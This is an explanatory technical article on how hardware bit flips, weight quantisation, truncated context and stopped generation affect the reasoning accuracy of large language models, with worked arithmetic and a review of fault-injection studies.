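# How hardware faults, quantisation and truncated context affect the reasoning of AI models

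## How a language model produces an answer and where it can be disturbed

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing which short piece of text should come next. The computation consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions on billions of stored numbers, and it runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. Developers usually test a model on working hardware, in the number format they intend to release, with the whole question in the input and enough room to finish the answer. But in use, a chip can return a wrong result, or an operator can store the numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. A long conversation can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once, and a length limit or a server failure can stop the model before it finishes.

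A disturbance is seldom obvious from the text a model produces. The last step of the computation selects a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary no matter how wrong the preceding numbers are, so a disturbed model can still return a fluent answer. Researchers therefore measure the damage on problems with known answers, mainly multi-step problems in mathematics, science and programming.

### From the question to the first token

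One problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, is to find how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints the problem with its solution: 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May, then 48 + 24 = 72 in all.

Software first splits a question into tokens (words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with an integer. The model turns each integer into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses both weights and activations. The weights are set during training and are the same for every user and question. The activations are intermediate values that the model computes from the input text.

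Information moves between tokens through an operation called attention. As Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, describe it, the model multiplies the activations at each position by weights to obtain three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the comparison yields a set of shares that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share:

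output at position t = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

A large share a₃ means the third token contributes heavily. In the clips problem, attention allows the vector at "half as many" to incorporate the 48 from earlier in the sentence. A second component of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron, then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer.

For the prompt, the model does all this in parallel, in a phase called prefill. At the end it assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the decoding software picks one: either the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the scores (sampling). Prefill also fills the KV cache, the store of keys and values that later steps will need. The cache can be large. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

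M = 2 · L · ℓ · d · (h_kv / h) · b

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the number of tokens, d the width of the vectors, h_kv / h the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads, and b the number of bytes per value; the factor 2 covers keys and values. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and one key-value head for every four attention heads. At 2 bytes per value, each token takes 131,072 bytes. A request of 100,000 tokens then needs about 13 billion bytes, which agrees with the figure of around 12 GB in *PrefillOnly* (2025) if one counts in binary gigabytes.

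Hardware faults and quantisation both change these numbers. A faulty chip can alter a stored weight or a computed activation, and how long the error lasts depends on which it alters. If one bit of a weight flips from 0 to 1, the chip multiplies by the wrong number for every token of the clips problem, in prefill and in each later step, until the weight is restored. A wrong activation arises in a single computation, but in prefill its effect can last longer, because the keys and values derived from it go into the cache and are used for every later token. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, model computation faults as bit flips in activations and memory faults as bit flips in weights.

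Quantisation changes far more numbers, but each by much less. It rounds each weight to the nearest value that a coarser format can represent, and some schemes also round the activations and the cache. If the permitted values lie 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. The model therefore works through the whole clips problem with slightly different numbers from those that training produced.

### From the first token to the final answer

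In the decode phase, which follows prefill, the model takes the token it has just produced, runs it through all the layers, computes attention over the cached keys and values, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and produces the next token. This loop repeats until generation meets a stopping criterion, such as a special end symbol (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

A model could produce "72" as its first token, but it usually writes out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought: half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72. Users originally prompted models to do this by adding an instruction like "think step by step" or by showing worked examples. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought, which are often hidden from the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts the hidden reasoning at anywhere from a few hundred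 to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Each token requires another pass through the model, so longer reasoning is more exposed to chip faults and more likely to be cut off by a length limit.

The prompt, reasoning and answer must all fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 or 1 million tokens for Claude models. The clips problem alone would never fill that, but in a very long conversation the April figure of 48 could be in the first message and the question about the total in the last. If the application drops the oldest messages to make room, the model receives the question without the 48. It may then generate a request for the missing figure, or a total based on an invented one. Some services instead replace old text with a summary (compaction), and the model then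 receives the 48 only if the summary includes it.

Services can also leave out a model's own earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, the interface removes the reasoning of previous turns from the conversation on older Claude models but keeps it by default on more recent ones. If a user asked a follow-up question about the clips, an older model would therefore have the answer 72 in its context but not the hidden steps behind it.

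Finally, generation can stop too early. Whoever sends a request normally sets a token budget, which caps the number of tokens the model may generate, including any hidden reasoning. If the model reaches the cap after "half of 48 is 24", the response contains a correct intermediate result but no total. When the reasoning is hidden, the budget can run out before any visible text appears; OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. Server problems can also interrupt generation. A connection can break mid-answer, or a busy server can interrupt one request and discard its KV cache to free memory for others. In the second case, the request can resume once the server has rebuilt the cache, so the answer is usually just delayed.

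### How the four disturbances differ

Hardware faults, quantisation, lost context and stopped generation differ in whether anyone intended them, whether they occur at random, and whether anyone is likely to notice them.

| Disturbance | Accidental or chosen | Random or systematic | Visible or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Accidental | Random for a soft error; systematic for a defective device | Silent unless a check on the hardware catches it |
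| Quantisation | Chosen | Systematic: the same weights change in the same way for every request | Silent in the answer; the operator knows |
| Lost context | A chosen rule, which takes effect when the text grows too long | Systematic: often the oldest text goes first | Depends on the settings of the service |
| Stopped generation | Chosen for a token budget, accidental for a server failure | A budget falls hardest on long answers; a server failure has little to do with the question | Usually flagged to the calling software, less reliably to the reader |

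Not all hardware faults are random. A soft error is transient. For example, a particle of radiation can change a bit without damaging the chip. A defective device has a lasting fault and can corrupt the same kind of computation repeatedly. Many chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and report some larger errors, but these codes do not cover every part of every chip. Engineers call a wrong result that triggers no error signal silent data corruption.

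When a conversation exceeds the context window, the result can depend on a setting that most readers of the answer will never see. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for its programming interface, lists two options. By default, the request fails with an error. If the programmer selects automatic truncation, the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation and answers from what remains, and the reply can look ordinary. Anthropic also returns an error when the input alone is too long, but notes that chat interfaces such as its own claude.ai can manage the window "first in, first out", which removes the oldest content first.

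Early stops are easier to detect. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field in every successful response that records why generation ended, with separate values for a natural end, an exhausted token budget and a full context window. Failed requests return an error code instead, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can display the message "Connection lost before a response was produced". These signals go to software first, so an application that ignores the field can present a partial solution as complete. This is presumably why Anthropic advises developers to append a notice to any truncated response.

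These differences also determine how researchers can study each condition. Rounding affects every request, so they can give the original and quantised models the same questions and compare their answers. Soft errors on any given chip are too rare to wait for, so researchers mostly change bits on purpose and repeat the trial thousands of times, or search the maintenance records of very large clusters.

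### Why one wrong token can matter

Language models are autoregressive: each new token depends on the ones before it. For a prompt X and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, *PrefillShare* (2026) writes the probability of the whole answer as a product, which in expanded form reads

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | X, y₁) · … · P(y_T | X, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Once the decoding software has picked y₂, every later factor is conditioned on it, and nothing in the formula distinguishes a token produced by a fault from a correct one. Suppose that a disturbance during the clips problem changes the plus sign in the second step to a minus. The next tokens then follow from "48 − 24", and the likely continuation is 24, which is the correct result of that subtraction but the wrong answer to the problem. Sun and colleagues show a similar case, in which a changed sign in an early step carries through to the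 final answer.

Many disturbances do not change the answer. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, so if the plus sign leads by a wide margin, a small error in the scores does not change the choice. A transient fault in that step may then have no lasting effect beyond slightly altered entries in the cache. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them. Even then, many token changes do not affect the result. If "altogether" becomes "in total", for example, the sum is still 72.

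Later text can also repair an error that the model has already written. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, that autoregressive models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors" and that solutions which go astray soon become unrecoverable, but the models of that time wrote short solutions and stopped. A longer chain of thought may include a check, for instance that the total for two months cannot be smaller than the figure for April, and the tokens of that check become input to the later steps just as the mistaken minus sign did. Sun and colleagues suggest that this kind of recovery explains why a chain of thought can make a model more robust to faults. Since a long chain gives a disturbance more places to enter but also gives the model more chances to undo it, measurement is needed to determine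 which effect is larger.

### The benchmarks, and what a score leaves out

Five sets of problems recur in the research:

- **GSM8K** contains about 8,500 school-level word problems, 1,000 of them reserved for testing, which take two to eight steps each.
- **MATH-500** is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- **AIME** uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose papers have 15 questions each, every answer being a whole number from 0 to 999.
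- **GPQA-Diamond** consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at graduate level.
- **LiveCodeBench** collects dated programming problems from online contests and runs each generated program against tests that the model has not been given.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records when each programming problem appeared so that evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than the model's training data. The AIME is a small test, with only 30 questions in one year's two papers, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points.

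The usual measure is accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer. It doesn't assess the steps, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Accuracy can also hide changes in the answers themselves. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after quantisation 50 of those answers become wrong while 50 wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, but the model has changed its answer to at least 100 questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses the word "flips" for such cases, but "answer changes" avoids confusion with flipped bits. In general, if r answers go from wrong to right and w go from right to wrong among N questions, accuracy changes by (r − w) / N, while the share of questions that switch between right and wrong is (r + w) / N.

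## What the arithmetic predicts for flipped bits and rounded weights

A number's storage format determines how much a flipped bit or a rounding step can change it. Matrix arithmetic then shows how that change spreads through a layer.

### What a flipped bit does in each format

FP16 and BF16, the two common 16-bit formats, both store a number in three parts: one bit for the sign, several bits for an exponent E, and the remaining bits for a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

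± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + f)

where the bias is a constant, 15 in FP16 and 127 in BF16, that makes room for numbers smaller than one. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7. BF16 therefore covers a much wider range, up to about 3 × 10³⁸ against 65,504 for FP16, but leaves larger gaps between neighbouring values.

Integer formats have no exponent. INT4 stores a whole number from −8 to 7, and software multiplies it by a scale, or step, that several weights share. If the step is 0.1, the integer 5 represents 0.5. The table shows how 0.5 changes when the first bit after the sign flips in the two floating-point formats, and when the top bit flips in INT4.

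| Format | 0.5 as stored | After the flip | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| BF16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| INT4, step 0.1 | 0101 (the integer 5) | 1101 (the integer −3) | −0.3 |

The top exponent bit adds 16 to E in FP16 and 128 in BF16, so switching it on multiplies the number by 2¹⁶ (65,536) or by 2¹²⁸. This bit is 0 for every number with a magnitude below 2, which includes most weights. Flipping any of the other 15 bits in such a number leaves the top exponent bit at 0, so the magnitude stays below 2. For example, a flip in the last fraction bit changes 0.5 to about 0.5005 in FP16 and 0.5039 in BF16. So only one of the 16 bits can turn a small weight into an enormous one, and Huang and colleagues found in experiments that flips of this bit did by far the most damage.

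In INT4, the four bits are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 steps, so flipping one bit changes a weight by at most 8 steps. Sun and colleagues use this limit to explain why quantised models withstood flipped weight bits better than the BF16 original.

However, the shared scale is a weak point. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a quantisation method that keeps the scale in FP16. If 128 weights share one scale and its top exponent bit flips, all 128 grow by a factor of 65,536. Such a flip is less likely than one in the weights, because only one of the group's 528 bits (512 for the weights and 16 for the scale) has this effect.

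### Rounding a group of weights

Symmetric 4-bit quantisation uses the following rule:

step = largest magnitude in the group / 7

rounded weight = step × round(weight / step)

The step size is the largest magnitude in a group of weights divided by 7, the largest positive integer in INT4. In a group of four weights, 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and −0.04, the largest magnitude is 0.70, so the step is 0.1. Dividing the weights by the step gives 1.2, −3.3, 7 and −0.4, which round to 1, −3, 7 and 0. If the group also contained an outlier of 7.0, the step would rise to 1 and three of the four original weights would round to 0.

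| Original weight | Rounded without the outlier | Rounded with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.0 | not in the group | 7 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step. Lin and colleagues put the average error at a quarter of a step, so making the step ten times larger makes the errors about ten times larger.

Papers calculate the step in different ways. Lin and colleagues divide the largest magnitude by 8. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an asymmetric version that divides the distance between the smallest and largest values by 15. For the four weights above, this gives a step of about 0.07, finer than 0.1 because it assigns no integers to the range between −0.70 and −0.33, where there are no weights. With the outlier in the group, the asymmetric step still rises to 0.49.

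### How the main methods limit rounding error

The simplest remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier coarsens the step only for the weights in its group. Liu and colleagues use groups of 128 consecutive weights. Smaller groups would isolate outliers better but require storing more scales. A 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight in a group of 128, but would add four bits per weight in a group of four. Each 4-bit weight would then take up 8 bits, which is half the size of a 16-bit weight instead of about a quarter.

 

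AWQ also takes activations into account, because an error in a weight matters in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, with 3-bit weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Plain rounding raised perplexity from the original model's 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in FP16 reduced it to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

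Mixed formats are awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching activations by s. Suppose the weight −0.33 in the group above multiplies an activation of 10. The exact product is −3.3, and plain rounding gives −3.0. With s = 2, the weight becomes −0.66 and rounds to −0.7, the activation becomes 5, and the product is −3.5. The error falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and over many weights the error would halve on average. But with s = 3, the weight would become −0.99, the largest in the group, and raise the rounding step for the other three. In the OPT-6.7B test, s = 2 gave a better perplexity (11.92) than s = 4 (12.36).

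*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) compensates for rounding errors instead. It rounds a layer's weights in a fixed order, adjusting the remaining weights after each one to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's original and quantised outputs on a set of sample inputs X. If the second and fourth weights of the group always receive the same input, only their sum, −0.37, matters. Plain rounding gives −0.3 and 0, a sum of −0.3. GPTQ rounds −0.33 to −0.3, adds the missing −0.03 to the last weight, which becomes −0.07, and rounds that to −0.1. The sum is now −0.4, so the error in the output falls from 0.07 to 0.03, even though the last weight is further from its original value.

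These adjustments depend on the sample inputs, and Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ may fit those inputs too closely and do worse on other kinds of text. According to *G²PTQ* (2026), GPTQ also assumes that training has fully converged, so it omits one term of the error formula; a later method, FOEM, restores that term.

Activations are harder to round than weights because their outliers are larger. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) use a rotation to spread the outliers across entries. The smallest version turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so 7.0 and 0.12 become 5.03 and 4.86. Larger versions spread an outlier more thinly. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a single 7.0 contributes only 7/√4,096, or about 0.11, to each entry. Rotating the weights to match cancels the effect on the product, so only rounding changes the output.

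Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *FlatQuant* that a fixed rotation ignores differences between layers and can leave the values uneven. They learn a separate invertible matrix for each layer, chosen to minimise the output error after rounding. For a width of 8,192, a full matrix would have 67 million entries, so they build it from a 64 × 64 and a 128 × 128 matrix, which have 20,480 entries in total.

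### How one wrong value spreads through a layer

A layer multiplies its input activations, a matrix X with one row per token, by its weight matrix W. For example, two tokens might have activations (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix might have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table shows the output when a fault changes either the first weight or the first activation from 1 to 101.

| Case | Output for token 1 | Output for token 2 |
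|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7, 4 | 15, 10 |
| Wrong weight | 107, 4 | 315, 10 |
| Wrong activation | 107, 204 | 15, 10 |

A wrong weight corrupts a whole column of the output, one entry for every token. The next matrix product mixes that entry into all the others, and Sun and colleagues traced a case where the entire output of the following layer was wrong. A wrong activation corrupts only the row for its own token, and the other rows stay correct until attention carries the error to later tokens. In decode, the activation matrix X has only one row, but a wrong weight affects that row again at every step.

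Normalisation can limit the size of an error in a token's vector, but it does not restore the lost information. Many models divide each token's vector by its length, up to a fixed scaling, before the next component uses it. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a fault changes the 3 to 32,768, the result is about (1, 0.0001). The huge value is gone and other tokens' vectors are unaffected, but the second entry is now close to 0 instead of 0.8. Normalisation helps less against a wrong weight, which damages every token's vector.

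### Whether small errors must compound

If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per token, a chain of 100 tokens would be entirely correct only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, but disputes that language models behave this way.

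On this model, a slight loss of precision that raised the error rate per step, p, from 0.1% to 0.2% would halve the length of task that an AI could handle. The success rate falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) steps, which is 693 steps at 0.1% and 346 at 0.2%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the same relation by assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent and that models never correct themselves, but reports that models violate both assumptions.

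Long chains of thought are also evidence against the simple model. It predicts that a chain of 10,000 tokens with a 1% error rate per token has about a 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ probability of success, and that a 90% success rate would require fewer than one error in 90,000 tokens. Reasoning models do solve problems with chains of this length, so it is more plausible that most wrong tokens are harmless or that the reasoning models correct them.

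If a model corrects nine out of ten of its own errors before they affect the answer, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates k key tokens, on which the rest of the text depends, from the other n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 10 of 100 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the others have an error rate of 0.01%, the success rate is about 90%. The formula still treats errors as independent, and it predicts a gentler decline only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text. If every new line of a calculation adds another key token, the success rate again declines exponentially.

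Independence between errors is especially doubtful for quantisation, because the same rounded weights are used at every step. Suppose that half of all questions are unaffected and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step answers would succeed instead of 37%, and the failures would cluster in the affected half. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, similarly describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophic, and calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

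In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different mechanism, in which small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula agreed well with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various repetitive tasks, with some deviations. If rounding adds to this accumulated error, it should do little harm on short tasks and much more on tasks that already bring a model close to the threshold.

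Liu and colleagues suggest that long chains of thought could be especially prone to accumulated quantisation error. The numerical evidence is mixed. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that the error in LLaMA-3-8B grew from layer to layer, but much less clearly along the input sequence. They measured the model's internal values, so their result does not rule out a wrong token that misleads the later reasoning.

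### Why the order of addition matters

Even without a fault or any quantisation, the same model can compute slightly different numbers. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on the order. FP16 cannot represent odd numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, and the usual rule rounds 2,049 to 2,048. Therefore

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and how it splits them can vary with the chip and the workload. Chips often keep running totals in a wider format, which makes the discrepancies much smaller than in this example, but the remaining differences can still contribute to the run-to-run variation that researchers measure in deployed services.

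Order-dependence also complicates error detection. Huang and colleagues describe a checksum for matrix products that adds up the rows of X, multiplies the result by W, and compares this product with the sum of the output rows. In the two-token example, both calculations give (22, 14). If a computation fault changes the output 7 to 107, the first entry of the output sum becomes 122 and no longer matches. Because the two calculations add numbers in different orders, a practical check has to tolerate small differences, and it misses faults smaller than the tolerance. It also misses a weight that was already wrong, since both calculations use the same weight.

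### From a changed number to a changed answer

The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its effect on the final answer. A weight that jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 makes no difference to a token if the activation it multiplies is zero, while an error in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Whether the answer changes depends on the activations, the margins between token scores and the text that follows, which researchers can learn only by running the model with the error in place.

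## Fault-injection experiments on running models

Researchers study the effects of bit flips mainly by flipping bits deliberately. They choose a bit in the model, flip it at a chosen moment while the model is answering a question, and compare the answer with one from an undisturbed run. Then they restore the bit and repeat the trial at another location. A model with billions of weights has too many bits to test one by one, so they pick locations at random and average the results over thousands or millions of trials.

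### Software injection and instruction-level injection

Most of these experiments use PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks that lets a user attach a small function, called a hook, to any layer of a model. To imitate a computation fault, the hook alters one value in a layer's output before the next layer uses it. To imitate a memory fault, the software flips bits in a stored weight before the model processes the question and flips them back after the answer.

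Sun and colleagues made over 13 million injections in this way, using about 4,800 hours of GPU time. Each trial contained one fault. For computation faults, they flipped one or two bits of a value at a randomly chosen token. For memory faults, they always flipped two bits of the same weight, because they assumed that error-correcting codes would repair a single flip. They targeted only the matrix multiplications inside the layers, which make up most of the computation.

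A hook can change the numbers in a model but not the machine instructions that produce them. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore injected faults at the instruction level in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They used NVBitFI, which intercepts instructions on an Nvidia GPU and flips a bit in a register, the small store that holds the values an instruction works on. Some of these values are memory addresses. In one of their examples, a flipped address bit made the GPU write a correct number to the wrong place in memory, which changed the output. If the corrupted address is invalid, the program usually crashes, which rarely happens when software injects faults into weights and activations.

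Instruction-level injection is closer to the hardware but very slow. Summarising one passage took trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues tested only one item from each of six datasets, on models with at most 3.2 billion parameters.

### Average losses, and what they hide

Sun and colleagues tested three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B) and a few specialised ones on nine datasets. They measured each loss as a percentage of the model's score without faults. The mean loss was 2.28%. The largest, 13.09%, came from memory faults in Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With a loss of that size, a model that normally solves 80 of 100 problems would solve about 70. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36% under the same conditions.

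Performance fell by an average of 3.2% on tasks that require a written answer and 1.65% on multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice tests, the software compares the model's scores for the given options, and a small disturbance seldom changes which option scores highest. In a written answer, one wrong token can lead to errors in all the later ones. A translation or summary can still be acceptable with some of these errors, but a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic usually makes the final answer wrong. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, had the largest average loss of all the datasets, 3.85%.

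Scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, barely changed on average and rose under computation faults. The rise seems more likely to be chance than a sign that flipped bits make a model more truthful. Sun and colleagues used only 100 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark, and a fault can happen to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

The wrong GSM8K answers were of two types. Most were subtly wrong, with an incorrect number or step in an otherwise fluent solution. The rest were distorted, for example into endless repetitions or meaningless tokens. Memory faults produced distorted text in 13.28% of outputs, computation faults in only about 1%. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults, where most of the wrong answers were distorted. The difference matters to people who rely on the answers, because a wrong subtraction can be harder to notice than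 a page of exclamation marks.

Sun and colleagues say their results challenge the conclusion of Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) that language models are "quite resilient" to transient faults. Agarwal and colleagues tested models of 39 to 223 million parameters on ten inputs per dataset. They judged outputs by word-for-word matching and a measure of text similarity, which, Sun and colleagues argue, may not capture whether the meaning is still correct. They also used a different injection tool, which Agarwal describes in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults* as a compiler-level tool for studying faults in CPUs, not GPUs.

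However, the two conclusions are similar. Many engineers would call a model "quite resilient" if a fault lowered its score by 2.28% on average. The stronger part of the objection is that this average combines many harmless bit flips with a few very damaging ones, and easy formats with multi-step reasoning.

Huang and colleagues made a second set of measurements with their own PyTorch tool, LLMFI. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B-chat and Gemma-7B on thirteen tasks, flipping one bit per trial and making ten injections per question in each setting. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on written ones. These are absolute losses, whereas Sun and colleagues report relative losses, which are larger numbers for the same drop. The largest loss on a written task was on HumanEval, a programming test. The models averaged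 42.4% on it without faults, so a loss of 5 points is a relative loss of about 12%. On GSM8K, the largest average loss was 2.2 points out of 61.2, or 3.6%, which is close to the 3.85% that Sun and colleagues found with different models and partly different faults.

### Where a fault does the most damage

In FP16, the damage comes almost entirely from the top exponent bit. Phi-3.5-mini normally scored 84.00% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, but 62.79% when computation faults during prefill hit that bit. If only that bit mattered, random flips across all 16 bits would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points on average. Random flips during prefill lowered it by 1.29 points, so the other 15 bits contributed almost nothing on average. The individual results for those bits are noisy, however, with accuracy ranging from 80.46% to 92.89%, sometimes above the fault-free score.

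Two flips in the same weight are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit. Across all thirteen tasks, Phi's average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.0% with one flip and to 61.9% with two, so the second flip more than doubled the loss. Chai and colleagues also found errors concentrated in the top exponent bit in 32-bit registers, where flipping it silently changed the output in up to 24.2% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

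The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues separated the pass that produces the first output token from the rest of prefill. On BoolQ, a computation fault in this pass lowered the score by 4.2 points on average, compared with 0.9 points earlier in prefill and nothing later on. This is largely because the first token is the answer in a multiple-choice test. On GSM8K, where the answer comes after several lines of working, computation faults lowered scores by between 0.8 and 1.3 points at all three stages.

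The first token did seem important in programming. On HumanEval, a computation fault at the first token lowered the score by 4.0 points, compared with only 0.4 for a fault at a random later step. Huang and colleagues caution that they drew the later step from up to 512 steps, so in short programs the fault could occur after the useful part of the answer was complete.

Some later steps are also fragile. In one GSM8K solution, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at each of 16 steps, every fourth one from the 4th to the 64th. Most of the steps tolerated nearly all the faults, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two of them. They report similar behaviour in other solutions and suggest that the critical tokens are those that carry the reasoning, such as the numbers in a calculation. This fits the idea that the rest of a text depends on a few key tokens, but they plotted only one solution and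 did not verify which tokens were critical.

Within a layer, the down-projection was the most vulnerable to faults. This is the step in the multi-layer perceptron that compresses each token's vector after an earlier step has expanded it to several times its width. Computation faults in the last layer's down-projection reduced BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues explain that compression concentrates an error in fewer numbers, while expansion spreads it out.

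Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, also found the down-projection fragile, but explained it differently. They injected errors into the matrix products of OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B and found that the output projection of the attention component was just as sensitive, although it does not compress anything. They attribute the fragility of both projections to the normalisation that follows them, in which one huge wrong value shrinks all the correct ones in the vector. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, credit normalisation with containing errors. The two accounts are compatible, since normalisation can contain an error and also shrink the correct values.

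Findings differ on which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was stable unless the fault was in one of the last three or four layers. Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% on a science test when the fault was in one of the first 29 layers, and about 80.3% when it was in one of the last three. Huang and colleagues argue that later layers can correct an early error, while an error near the end directly affects the token scores. Xie and colleagues found earlier layers somewhat more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama3.2-3B was by far its most fragile.

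Differences in experimental design may explain this. Huang and colleagues placed one fault in the pass for a single token, so an early error could affect only that token's vector. Xie and colleagues put errors into every component of a layer throughout prefill, so an early error reached the keys and values that all later layers stored for the whole prompt.

Huang and colleagues found that direct flips in the KV cache lowered scores on the science test by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, less than flips in the weights did. But the effect varied sharply between neighbouring layers of Phi, which scored 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's. They have no confirmed explanation for the difference.

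### Why the headline figures differ

The main figures from Chai and colleagues are much higher than these losses of a few per cent, mostly because they count more than wrong answers. They class an outcome as abnormal if the program crashes or if even one token differs from the undisturbed output, whether or not the answer is still correct. By this measure, a single fault led to an abnormal outcome in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults in the same run did so in 85.6%.

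Crashes are more common than silent errors. They don't directly threaten the correctness of an answer, because the operator knows about the crash and can run the question again. In a separate test with one fault per run, Chai and colleagues collected 200 silent errors from 3,000 runs on each model. Even if all 200 came from a single model, that would be less than 7% of its runs. Of the silent errors, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses.

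Nor does the rise to 85.6% show that faults reinforce one another. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal outcome, then eight faults would cause one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.86

which is almost exactly the measured rate.

Chai and colleagues also report that GSM8K was among the more robust tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues found it the most vulnerable. Some of the models still gave a correct GSM8K answer in about 60% of runs with eight faults. But this result comes from a single problem, chosen because the model reliably solved it without faults. GPT-2 solves only about 1% of GSM8K, so a problem it reliably solves is not typical. The comparison between tasks is also uneven, because a maths answer can stay correct when the wording changes, while a measure of text prediction is affected by even slight changes in the model's scores. Sun and colleagues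 tested many more problems, so their results are better evidence about arithmetic.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, studied what kind of wrong answer a fault produces. They flipped each bit of the weights with a fixed probability, the bit error rate, rather than injecting one fault at a time, and varied this rate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. A model with 7.6 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits, so on average 0.12 bits would flip at the lowest rate, 12 at 10⁻¹⁰ and about 12 million at the highest. The highest rate represents conditions far worse than those in an ordinary data centre.

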